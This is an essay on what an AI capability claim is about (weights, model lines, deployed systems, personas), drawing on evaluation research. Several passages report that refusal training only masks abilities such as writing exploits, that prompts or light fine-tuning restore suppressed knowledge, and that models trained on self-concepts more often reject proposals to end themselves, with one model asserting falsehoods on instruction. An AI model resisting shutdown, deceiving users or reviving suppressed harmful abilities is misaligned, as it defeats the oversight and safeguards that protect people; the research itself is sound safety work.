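A threshold circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which checks whether at least (or at most) a given number of its inputs are 1. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, and d⊕ is the depth needed to add n numbers approximately. The formula does not include the input length, n, so a longer input can make the circuit larger but not deeper. For example, if d⊕ were 5, a transformer with 48 layers would need a circuit of depth 915 whether the input had 100 tokens or a million.

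The proof replaces parts of the transformer with look-up tables. A function that takes c log n bits has at most 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, taking logarithms to base 2. A circuit of depth 3 and size polynomial in n can list all of them. Simulating a layer takes three rounds of look-ups and two sums, which gives 9 + 2d⊕, and the initial 3 is for encoding the tokens and their positions. The tables can contain any function of the permitted size. Retraining M changes the entries in the tables, so the theorem is an "every version" claim that covers the January weights, the April weights and every other setting the architecture allows, without any need to test them.

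The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC0. Complexity theorists generally believe, but have not proved, that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If so, these transformers cannot solve every instance of some problems in P, such as systems of linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal also list AI planning among these problems. But the limit applies only to exact solutions and sufficiently long inputs, so M could still solve every planning problem that any customer gives it.

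Later work shows that the limit depends more on the assumption of fixed depth than on the assumption of limited precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to arithmetic far more precise than anyone could use in practice. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer whose depth grows with log n can determine whether a directed graph contains a path between two points, a problem that is probably outside TC0. Making the layers wider doesn't help unless the width grows drastically with the input.

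M is most likely to break the single-pass assumption. When a model reasons step by step, it reads its own earlier output, and the theorem no longer applies. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, transformers of a slightly modified design can simulate any finite automaton, a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state. They could not do this in one pass unless two complexity classes that researchers think are different are the same. It is not enough for the number of steps to grow with log n, since *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that such a transformer stays within TC0.

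So the theorem is about a transformer used in a certain way. A customer who lets M reason at length is using the same architecture, and possibly the same weights, but the proof doesn't apply to that use.

### From tested models to language models in general

The theorem does not support the similar-looking claim that "language models cannot plan" if the speaker means ordinary models with no limit on the length of their reasoning. The evidence for that claim has to come from tests. If researchers give planning problems to ten models and all ten fail, they still need a reason to think that other language models are similar in the relevant way before they can extend the result to language models in general.

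A metallurgist can learn a lot about copper from one sample, because all copper has much in common at the atomic level. Language models differ in size, data and training, and the next model isn't a random draw from the existing ones. Its developers may have read about the ten failures and trained against them. Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that developers are likely to deliberately reproduce successes from one generation to the next and to try to avoid repeating failures. Four successes in a row are therefore better evidence that the fifth version will succeed than four failures are that it will fail. They don't guarantee another success, though, because an update can break something by accident.

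A claim can also be about a learner. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. Suppose one training method needs 1,000 examples to bring a model to a score of 80% on an unfamiliar kind of problem, and another needs 100,000. The first method is the more efficient learner, but a test of either finished model alone would not reveal the difference.

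If a capability claim is about a learner in this sense, retraining exercises the capability instead of replacing the thing that has it. January's M and April's M are two products of the same learner, and April's new skills are evidence of what the learner could do all along. This is perhaps the best case for attributing a capability to something that outlasts any snapshot, but it applies only to claims about learning. "M can write working code" is about a skill already trained into M, and a very efficient learner might never have seen any code. The learner can also change, since developers revise their training methods as well as their weights. Before crediting the learner with April's improvement, an evaluator would have to check that the developer used the same method in both months and did not just supply more data.

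### What holds a line together

A developer can give an existing name to any model. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name deepseek-chat when it changed the model behind it. Suppose that in June M's developer licenses a rival's model, which shares no weights or training data with the old one, and releases it as M. If a shared name is enough to put two models in the same line, both belong to it, even though the old model's test results give no particular reason to expect anything of the new one. Whether "M can write working code" is true of the line would then depend partly on what the developer chose to call the new model.

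Using descent instead of names has its own problems. If each version must develop from the weights of an earlier one, then a fresh pretraining run ends the line, even if the same team uses the same data and customers notice only an improvement. And if the developer publishes M's weights and 5,000 companies fine-tune them, all the resulting models descend from M, but few people would say that M can give legal advice because one of these companies taught its copy to do so. Legislators can lay down a rule, as the European Union does for a model's lifecycle, but a legal rule need not group together versions with similar capabilities.

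The defender also cannot require every version of M to do what M does. "M can write working code" could then never become false, because any version that couldn't would not count as M.

Defenders of this view can best reply by limiting it to lines whose versions share something that explains their common capabilities, such as the training data, the methods, or a set of tests that each release has to pass. The name is then a fallible sign that these things have stayed the same, and in June the sign is wrong. Limited this way, the view helps predict what the next version can do, but it explains less well what people mean. A customer who says in June that M can write code is surely talking about the model now in service, whatever its relation to the old one.

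### Old failures and current models

Bowman is mainly concerned with underclaiming, his term for implying that the best current systems are less capable than they are. Talking about kinds of model makes this mistake easy. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that automatic alterations to a reading-comprehension test could cause leading models to answer wrongly without misleading people. The best model they studied scored 81 on the original questions and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet-Base, scored 89 on the original questions and 69 on the same altered set. Bowman found later papers still citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

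He also randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, which came out in 2018. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Researchers could have studied DeBERTa with almost the same tools.

The old results remain true of the old models, but it is a mistake to infer from them that the current version fails, or even that every version does. A phrase such as "language models" makes this mistake easy to miss. Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

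The problem appears to have grown since. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. They measured how far the best model in each paper trailed the most capable one available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is roughly 30% more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it was widening by about four points a year. They also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested.

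The size of the gap is uncertain. Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed one 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers in the analysis that did give a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimate also depends on what "ChatGPT" refers to, because many papers give only that name, which has covered several models. Gringras and Salahshoor treated a bare "ChatGPT" as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. When they instead guessed the model from the paper's date, the overall median fell to 9.01.

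Gringras and Salahshoor's data also bear on Bowman's emphasis on failures. If researchers mainly used outdated models to show what AI can't do, papers with negative conclusions should have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. They found no such difference, which suggests that the lag comes from how researchers work in general and not from a wish to make AI look bad. This finding doesn't remove Bowman's concern, because an old failure is less likely than an old success to hold for newer models.

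A large gap doesn't show that a paper's conclusion is false of newer models, and Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a smaller audit of 40 hand-picked publications, found that the newest model named was typically about nine months old. It also warns against assuming that old evidence is obsolete. A 500-day-old study can still be the best account of what it measured, and even a 20-day-old benchmark result can mislead if its author states it as a result about "AI".

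In medicine the delay is longer. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports that the average time from a model's release to the publication of a study naming it rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026. For randomised trials, the median delay was 21 months. This longer delay appears to come from the choice of model rather than from the slowness of trials. Of the randomised trials, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials of families still under development were no further behind than other studies, although there were only 22 of them. Half of the 58 randomised trials that named a model family gave no version, access date or similar detail, so readers cannot tell which snapshot those results describe.

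## The view that a claim is about the deployed system or its character

Even an exact version number leaves out much of what determines a score. Suppose an evaluator gives one snapshot of M 500 problems in multiplying five-digit numbers. M solves 60 when it has to answer immediately, 380 when it can write out its working, and 495 with a calculator. The weights are the same each time, so "M is good at multiplication" seems to be about a system that includes the instructions and the calculator.

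On the system view, the bearer of a capability claim is the deployed system, meaning a snapshot together with its system prompt, tools, memory, filters, routing and serving software. The argument starts from the fact that weights produce no answers without at least a prompt and a sampling procedure, so every test of a model is a test of some system built on it. Developers usually look for a set-up that works well, and the score they publish under a model's name is then roughly

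score(m) ≈ max score(s), over all s in S(m),

where S(m) is the set of systems that contain model m and that the rules of the test allow. For M, the published figure would be 380 out of 500 if the rules exclude calculators and 495 if they allow them.

Defenders of fixed weights can accept this formula. Harding and Sharadin already ask whether a model succeeds under at least some background conditions, and the 380 result is a good answer to that question because M wrote all the working itself. The 495 result fits their view less well because the calculator did the multiplying, just as a second program could do M's coding for it. Defenders of the system view can describe this result more simply by saying that M and the calculator together can multiply.

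### Where the system begins and ends

Sun and colleagues would put the calculator in the system but outside the model, because they define the model as only its trained parameters and architecture. They describe two disputes in which this distinction mattered. In one, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model then behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added new disclosures. These changed the system, but the personal data may have remained in the model's weights.

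The other dispute concerned Clearview AI, which trained a facial-recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators objected that the system violated privacy, the company replied that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of facial data. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, but the company's defence depended on treating a complaint about the system as a complaint about one of its parts.

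A claim about a deployed system also needs a rule for what counts as part of the system. A chat product with web search gives different answers when web pages change, but nobody would count the whole web as part of the product. One workable rule is to include whatever the provider controls and the user can't change. By this rule, the search tool is part of the system and the pages it finds are background conditions. Harding and Sharadin take a similar approach to what a model can do in a particular deployment. Their evaluator uses the kinds of queries expected in that deployment, holds fixed everything the developer controls, and varies only what users can vary, which in a chat product is mostly the prompt.

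### One model under two harnesses

On the same day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 test under two different harnesses, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

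In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The gap remains when both harnesses use the same setting for how much the model reasons, although the two best scores came from different settings. At "high", Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. At "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%.

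ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the other harness to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a set-up where it could write and execute code, and credits those results to the model and its tools together.

A defender of fixed weights can say that 99.9% measures what Astra can do, since the reasoning that the adapter preserved was Astra's own, like M's written working, and that 62.7% measures what Astra can do with a worse memory. The two harnesses therefore support the system view less strongly than the calculator does, but they show that changing the harness can matter as much as retraining. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without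 any new training.

People who overlook the harness can attribute its effect to the model. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in a different harness with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The gap between those scores is 92.1 points. With both models in the Standard harness, the gain is 54.9 points, which is still large. The other 37.2 points come from the difference in harness.

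### One set of weights under two names

DeepSeek kept one name for different models, while Anthropic has given two names to one set of weights. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards, and its *System Card* (2026) specifies that they are two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable is available to everyone and blocks certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted users.

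If capability claims are about weights, Fable 5.1 can do whatever Mythos 5.1 can do. This would surprise a member of the public who asked Fable for help with a blocked task. In practice, Anthropic makes claims about both the weights and the deployed system. It tests Mythos to learn about the model's underlying capabilities and Fable to learn what ordinary users will experience, and it labels the results accordingly. This division is sensible, but Anthropic describes Mythos in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones, so a failure by Mythos might still come from a safeguard rather than the weights.

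The previous version, Fable 5, is a harder case for the view that each name refers to one set of weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it automatically sent certain high-risk requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user who asked Fable 5 one of these questions could therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8's weights. A wrong answer would be Opus 4.8's error on the fixed-weights view and Fable 5's on the system view. The user would probably agree with the system view, but an engineer trying to fix the error would need to know which model produced it.

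### The perfect filter

Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that stops a model every time it is about to produce a certain kind of harmful output. They conclude that the system made up of the model and the filter lacks the ability to produce such output, while the model itself keeps it. In their terms, the model has the generic ability but lacks the "deployment-specific" one, because the filter masks it, much as packing material masks a glass's fragility.

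Both statements can be true because they have different bearers, and which one matters depends on who might get past the filter. Customers can't, so the claim about the system tells them what to expect. A thief who copies the weights leaves the filter behind, so a security team needs the claim about the model. The claim about the model also helps to predict the effects of updates. If the developer removes the filter in April, the system gains an ability overnight without any training, and a regulator who had asked only about the system would have had no warning. (Training can also produce something like a filter inside the weights, where it is much harder to separate from the rest of the model.)

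A deployed system can also have an ability that its model lacks in general. In another of Harding and Sharadin's vase examples, a man cannot recognise forged Ming vases but has memorised which of an auctioneer's vases are forgeries. He can do the auctioneer's work well as long as no new vase arrives. Similarly, an insurer's customer-service system that only receives 200 fixed questions could answer them all from memory. It would then be true that the system can answer its customers' questions, even if the model cannot answer questions about insurance in general.

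### Systems that change in use

It is harder to say what a capability claim is about when the system changes as people use it. Some systems store information from earlier conversations, and some adjust their own weights while they read or answer. Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Update Counts* that two such systems can make the same total number of updates and still be in different states when they answer a question, if one makes its second update before answering and the other makes it afterwards.

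One of their experiments used a model with about 760 million parameters and 24 layers, divided into four bands of six. One band updated at every opportunity, and the others updated at every second, fourth and eighth opportunity. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible schedules, one for each way of assigning the four rates to the bands. How many of the schedules have diverged by the time the model answers depends on how many update opportunities it has had. In short inputs, there is one opportunity for every 16 tokens.

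| Opportunities before the answer | Bands that have updated | Distinct histories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | the fastest | 4 |
| 2 or 3 | the two fastest | 12 |
| 4 or more | at least the three fastest | 24 |

After one opportunity, for example, the schedules differ only in which of the four bands has updated, so there are four histories. The 24 systems therefore behave identically when the question is very short, despite their different schedules, but they can differ considerably when the input is long. On a test of finding one item in a long text, their accuracy ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%, although they all made the same number of updates. This was one model on one task, so the range may be different elsewhere.

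The order of updates can matter as well as their number. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a fixed set of deterministic updates, the number of times each is applied always determines the final state only if every pair of updates gives the same result in either order. For example, if one update doubles a weight and another adds 1 to it, a weight of 3 becomes 7 when the doubling comes first and 8 when it comes second.

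If a capability claim is about the system at a single moment, that system may no longer exist by the time anyone has finished testing it. It seems better to treat the claim as being about the starting state together with the rules for updating it. The provider builds this combination, and an evaluator can restart it from the beginning. The updates that precede an answer are then background conditions, which the evaluator has to report along with the prompt.

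A claim about a deployed system or its character needs more testing than a claim about a fixed system. Zhao and colleagues tested six selected settings of one method for editing facts in models. With all six, the models learned the new fact immediately, but no setting met the requirements for remembering it later and leaving unrelated answers unchanged. An evaluator who tested only right after the edit would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

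### What a claim about honesty is about

The claim that a system is honest describes a propensity, so it holds only relative to certain conditions. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines a trait as a score on a model's behaviour over a range of inputs, such as the percentage of questions it answers truthfully. A model shows a trait consistently if its scores on repeated samples stay close to one value, as measured by the mean squared deviation. For example, scores of 100, 90 and 80 have the same average as three scores of 90, but their mean squared deviation from 90 is (100 + 0 + 100)/3, or about 67, rather than 0.

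A character, on this account, is a collection of traits. Ward and colleagues found that the consistency of some traits varied with a model's size, fine-tuning and prompt. In some contexts truthfulness stayed steady through a conversation, and in others the model's behaviour mirrored what it had already said. The models they tested are now old, but more recent results also depend heavily on the conditions. In simulated scenarios, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more honest than earlier Claude models, and less likely to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was also more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt instruction to assert something false, if it judged the harm to be low. A company could use such a prompt to make a dishonest product from weights that are honest by default.

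Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what the mind in a language model would be, if there is one, and these candidates can also be what has a character. A claim that a system is honest doesn't require any of them to have a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise David Chalmers's (2025) taxonomy of the candidates. Chalmers rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have a single character. A piece of hardware is also a poor candidate, because servers in different cities can process successive parts of one conversation, and one chip can handle many conversations at once.

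The remaining candidate is the virtual instance, a model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. If the service switches to a different model halfway through, one conversation contains two virtual instances. Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each continues the conversation from the one before.

Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a better candidate than the thread because a model carries much more information from one token to the next than the text records. In Llama 3 70B, which is much smaller than the largest current models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate connections to earlier tokens. A model that takes over halfway receives the text but has to build its own connections.

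Beckmann and Butlin also propose two candidates that involve personas, the characters a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant in most chat products. Researchers have found "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that organise these characters, and fine-tuning on a narrow task can bring out a quite different persona. One candidate ties the persona to a single conversation, and the other ties it to the model. Beckmann and Butlin think neither is easy to dismiss.

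To compare these possible subjects of a claim, suppose M is honest in its usual role as an assistant. A user persuades it to play a swindler, and in that role it lies to him about ordinary facts. The developer later retrains M.

| Bearer | When M plays the swindler | When the developer retrains M |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Still honest by default, but not in every role | Different weights, which need a new test |
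| Conversation | No longer honest | Ends, or continues as a thread whose honesty may change |
| Persona | The assistant is still honest but no longer answering | Survives if the new weights produce the same character |
| Deployed system | Still honest by default, but not in every conversation | The same product with a new part, and its honesty may change |

For most purposes, a conversation is too brief to be what a claim is about. A customer who wants to know whether M is honest is asking about conversations that haven't started yet. Personas are more attractive because they would explain how an assistant could stay honest while its weights change. But honesty may be part of what defines the persona. If so, nobody could ever catch the assistant lying, because any lie would show that another persona had taken over. Ward and colleagues define a character as a collection of traits, which has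 this consequence if honesty is one of them. Identifying a persona by its internal directions would avoid this problem, but those directions belong to particular weights, and someone would have to find them again after retraining.

For most purposes, then, "it is honest" is best treated as a claim about the deployed system, stated with the conditions under which the system is honest. A developer that wants to know what other companies could do with the model should also make the claim about the weights, and test them with prompts that encourage lying.

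Asking a system what it is wouldn't settle what a capability claim refers to, as Hao and Ho (2026) show in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on short dialogues about identity, with 1,200 dialogues for each of five conceptions of the self: the weights, the running process, the model family, the goal and the preferences. A model that identifies with its weights should regard retraining as producing a different individual, while one that identifies with its family should regard itself as unchanged.

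Hao and Ho then asked the models whether an identical copy running elsewhere was them. The original models answered yes in fewer than 1% of responses. After training, models that identified with their weights answered yes in 70% of responses, those that identified with their preferences in 83%, and those that identified with a running process in 0%. The same model can learn any of these answers, so its answer is evidence about its training, not about what a claim such as "M is honest" refers to.

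A self-conception can still affect behaviour. The training dialogues contained no preferences or intentions, but models trained on them became more likely to reject proposals to end whatever they identified with. The average increase ranged from 8 percentage points for models that identified with their goals to 52 for those that identified with a running process. These were choices in hypothetical scenarios, so it is unclear how well they predict what a deployed system would do. But they suggest that a developer who changes how a model describes itself should test its behaviour again, even if the new description seems harmless.

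### Too many systems to test

The main objection to the system view is that it creates too many separate subjects of capability claims. Three snapshots, ten system prompts, four sets of tools and two filter settings make 240 different systems. If each user's system also has its own memory, there are as many systems as users. Nobody can test them all, and a result for one is not, strictly, a result for any other. The fixed-weights view also creates extra models, but hardly any of them are ever used, whereas each of the 240 systems may have customers.

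Defenders of the system view can reply that deployment decisions concern exactly these systems. A hospital that buys an assistant will use it with a particular prompt and particular tools, and its staff will rely on the answers this combination gives. If a test of the bare model is poor evidence about the hospital's system, it is poor evidence whatever we take the claim to refer to. Counting 240 bearers instead of three also doesn't reduce how much we can learn about one from a test of another.

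An evaluator can sometimes calculate a limit on how much two systems' scores could differ. Zhao and colleagues prove that if two update schedules lead to different histories on a fraction s of the test questions, the systems' average scores can differ by at most s times the range of the score. This assumes that the systems start in the same state and that the recorded histories include everything in the schedules that could affect the score. In one of their comparisons, swapping two update rates changed the history on one of 1,954 questions, so it could change accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. The observed change was zero.

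The same reasoning applies to some ordinary updates. If a new filter affects the answers to only 2% of the test questions, the score can change by at most two points, so the old result is still a good guide. A new system prompt, however, becomes part of every input and could change any answer, so the evaluator has to rerun the test or find another reason to expect a similar score.

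## Whether training removes a capability or only stops it from showing

Suppose the January snapshot of M wrote a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) for 70 of 100 test flaws. The developer then trains M to refuse such requests, and the April snapshot refuses all 100. M may have lost the ability to write exploits, or it may have kept the ability and stopped showing it. A content filter would also keep exploits from customers, but it is separate from the model, so it is easy to say that the model behind it still has the ability. This is harder to say after refusal training, which changes the model's own weights, because whatever now blocks the exploits is part of the model.

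### Finks and masks

On the simplest analysis of dispositions, a thing is disposed to respond in some way to a trigger if and only if it would respond that way if the trigger occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample that C. B. Martin published in 1994. A device he called an electro-fink is attached to a live wire and makes the wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if a conductor touched it. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live at the moment of contact. A fink is something that removes or adds a disposition just when the trigger occurs.

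David Lewis responded in 1997 that a thing has a disposition if some intrinsic property of it, together with the trigger, would cause the response provided the thing kept that property for long enough. The live wire has free electrons and would conduct if it kept them, so on his analysis it counts as live even with the device attached.

This doesn't help with masks, such as the packing material around a fragile glass. A packed glass keeps its whole structure when someone strikes it, but doesn't break. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, argues that the two cases need different explanations. A fink removes the disposition before the object would respond, whereas a mask interrupts the process leading from trigger to response. A mask can also be partial. If bubble wrap lowers a glass's chance of breaking from 100% to 10%, Turyn counts it as a mask even when the glass breaks.

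M's weights normally stay the same while it answers a request, so the request can't remove an ability from the snapshot the way a fink would. (A service that hands dangerous requests to a weaker model comes closer to a fink, because the request changes which weights produce the answer.) If April's M still has the ability to write exploits, the refusal training has masked it.

### Whether a thing can mask its own disposition

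In the standard examples, whatever masks a disposition is outside the object that has the disposition, and some philosophers think it has to be. Sungho Choi imagines an object that has the microstructure of a fragile glass but also has an intrinsic property that would change that microstructure if anyone struck it. He thinks this object is not fragile. If he is right, and April's M would refuse to write exploits under all conditions because of its own weights, then it can't write them.

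Randolph Clarke disagrees. Tugby's *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions* (2016) gives two reasons for Clarke's view. First, the object has a part that would ordinarily give it the disposition. A person with a weightlifter's muscles seems strong, even if some other feature of his body makes him fail whenever he tries to lift something heavy. Second, internal and external interference play the same causal role, so it would be odd to allow one and rule out the other. Lauren Ashwell similarly argues in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) that anyone who accepts finks and masks at all should accept intrinsic ones.

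Choi replies that this reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. Aluminium has the same kind of microstructure as metals that rust, but it forms a protective oxide skin when exposed to oxygen. Clarke would apparently have to say that aluminium is disposed to rust and that the skin masks this disposition.

Tugby tries to separate plausible cases of internally blocked dispositions from absurd ones. He imagines a robot that carries enough charge to kill anyone who touches it, and a component that disconnects the battery at the moment of contact. If the robot isn't disposed to electrocute people, it is hard to see why it needs the component. Tugby doubts that the robot would gain this disposition only when an engineer removed the component, because removing a part adds nothing that could confer a new disposition. He concludes that a thing has an internally blocked disposition if it has a part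 that would ordinarily confer the disposition, and if someone could remove the blocking part without adding anything. Aluminium fails the second condition, because the only way to stop it from forming its oxide skin is to turn it into a different material.

This test is hard to apply to a neural network. Some safety training leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies their effect. If M's developer stores the adapter separately, anyone with the files can detach it and get the January weights back, so M passes the test. But the developer could also merge the adapter into the original weights. The resulting snapshot would give the same outputs but have no separate part to remove. Tugby's conditions are only meant to be sufficient, so the test is then inconclusive, even though what M can do surely doesn't depend on how the developer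 stores it.

### The argument from trying

Harding and Sharadin reach a conclusion close to Clarke's without relying on removable parts. They discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores become the reward for further training. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model has an ability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.
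2. Training from human feedback makes a model much less likely to try to do harmful things.
3. For most abilities, this training doesn't change how well the model does when it tries.

It follows that the training leaves most harmful abilities in place and makes them harder to elicit.

The third premise is the most open to doubt, and Harding and Sharadin give four reasons to accept it. The training changes the weights very little compared with the earlier training. The usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. Further fine-tuning easily undoes the training's effect, even when nobody intends it to, and suitable prompts get around it.

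The first two reasons are fairly weak, because a small change can do a lot of damage. Deleting one line, for example, can stop a program from running. The third is only indirect evidence about April's M, because on Harding and Sharadin's view the fine-tuned model is a different model. The fourth is much stronger, because if a prompt gets April's M to write working exploits, the April weights can write them.

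For example, an evaluator might find a prompt under which April's M attempts 40 of the 100 exploits and 28 of them work. That is 28% of the requests but 70% of the attempts, the same rate as in January if M attempted all 100 then. The training would appear to have changed only how often M tries. If only 8 of the 40 worked, the success rate would be 20%, and the training may have damaged the ability as well. Before concluding this, the evaluator would have to rule out that the prompt made M write worse code or that M attempted only the harder cases.

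Harding and Sharadin concede that a perfectly trained model would be a problem for their account. If no prompt could get April's M to attempt an exploit, it would seem natural to say that the training had removed the ability. But it might still be true that M would succeed if it tried, in which case their definition says that M has the ability. They are not sure that this conditional has a definite truth value, given how little they mean by "trying". Their test procedure doesn't help either, because the evaluator discards every output that isn't an attempt and would have nothing left to score.

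The repair Harding and Sharadin suggest comes from work by Mandelkern and colleagues on human abilities. In that account, someone can do X if some action is practically available to her and trying to do it would typically lead her to do X. This also covers a dancer who flails when she tries to dance, because trying makes her nervous, but dances well when she just tries to follow her partner. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin propose measuring how available an action is by the total probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. If every action that would lead to an exploit has practically zero probability under every prompt, M can't write exploits.

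The repair gives the right answer for the perfectly trained model, but it makes ability a matter of degree. Suppose the best available prompt gets April's M to attempt an exploit once in 10,000 requests. A person who asks ten times will almost certainly see no attempt, while someone who can pay for a million requests should expect about 100. Whether writing exploits is "practically available" to M then depends on how many requests the person asking can pay for.

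### An ability within a budget

Since a person with M's weights can also spend money on changing them, the definition can state the price explicitly. A snapshot *has X within budget b* if some update costing at most b yields a snapshot that reliably does X. If c(m) is the cost of the cheapest such update to snapshot m, then

m has X within budget b if and only if c(m) ≤ b.

When the budget b is zero, the claim is about the snapshot as it stands. A larger budget can add abilities but not remove them. The definition builds on Harding and Sharadin's suggestion to measure elicitation by the resources fine-tuning takes.

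*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares models that had been made worse at a chosen subject in different ways. One had undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. For the others, the researchers had filtered most of the text on the subject out of the training data, either weakly or strictly. The paper measures how much text on the subject each model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on everything. The unlearned model needed 13 million tokens, the weakly filtered one 85 million and the strictly filtered one 92 million.

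| Budget (tokens) | Unlearned model | Weak filtering | Strict filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | no | no | no |
| 20 million | yes | no | no |
| 90 million | yes | yes | no |
| 100 million | yes | yes | yes |

The three models are indistinguishable with a budget of 10 million or 100 million tokens, but with 20 million, only the unlearned model has the knowledge.

As the budget grows, the definition describes what a model could learn more than what it can do. Tugby borrows an example from Sydney Shoemaker, in which knife-shaped butter could cut wood if somebody first turned it into steel. The butter could gain this ability but doesn't have it now. Similarly, even a network with random weights could learn to write exploits with a budget as large as that of M's original pretraining.

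No value of b marks the exact point where having an ability becomes being able to acquire it, but a comparison helps. Take a twin of the model that has the same design but never learned X, and calculate

saving = 1 − c(model) / c(twin).

The saving is 1 if the model needs no updating and 0 if it needs as much as the twin. With the weakly filtered model as the twin, the unlearned model's saving is 1 − 13/85, or about 0.85, so it apparently still had most of what it would otherwise have had to learn.

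These figures are only upper bounds on the training needed to bring out the ability. Nobody can try every possible update, so a smaller one may work, and a failed attempt at a given size doesn't show that no update of that size would work. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of the effort required, because some text is much harder to obtain than other text.

### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

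*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared absent knowledge with suppressed knowledge on a larger scale. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers removed documents likely to contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The strictest filter used a keyword list and removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. To produce suppressed knowledge, they applied "circuit breaking" to finished models, which trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text no longer resembles what it was before.

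The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions that served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Before any further training, filtering and circuit breaking had similar effects. Circuit breaking lowered scores somewhat more on the multiple-choice questions, while filtering lowered them more on the other version, where it reduced the models to chance. An evaluator couldn't have told from these scores alone which models had never learned the biology.

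The filtered and circuit-broken models responded differently to fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps, and report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with existing safeguards. A more informative experiment used ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models' biology scores quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since the Wikipedia text didn't teach the filtered models the answers, it is unlikely to have taught them to the circuit-broken models, which must have known them already. Light fine-tuning can therefore restore behaviour that earlier training suppressed, even when the new data have little to do with that behaviour.

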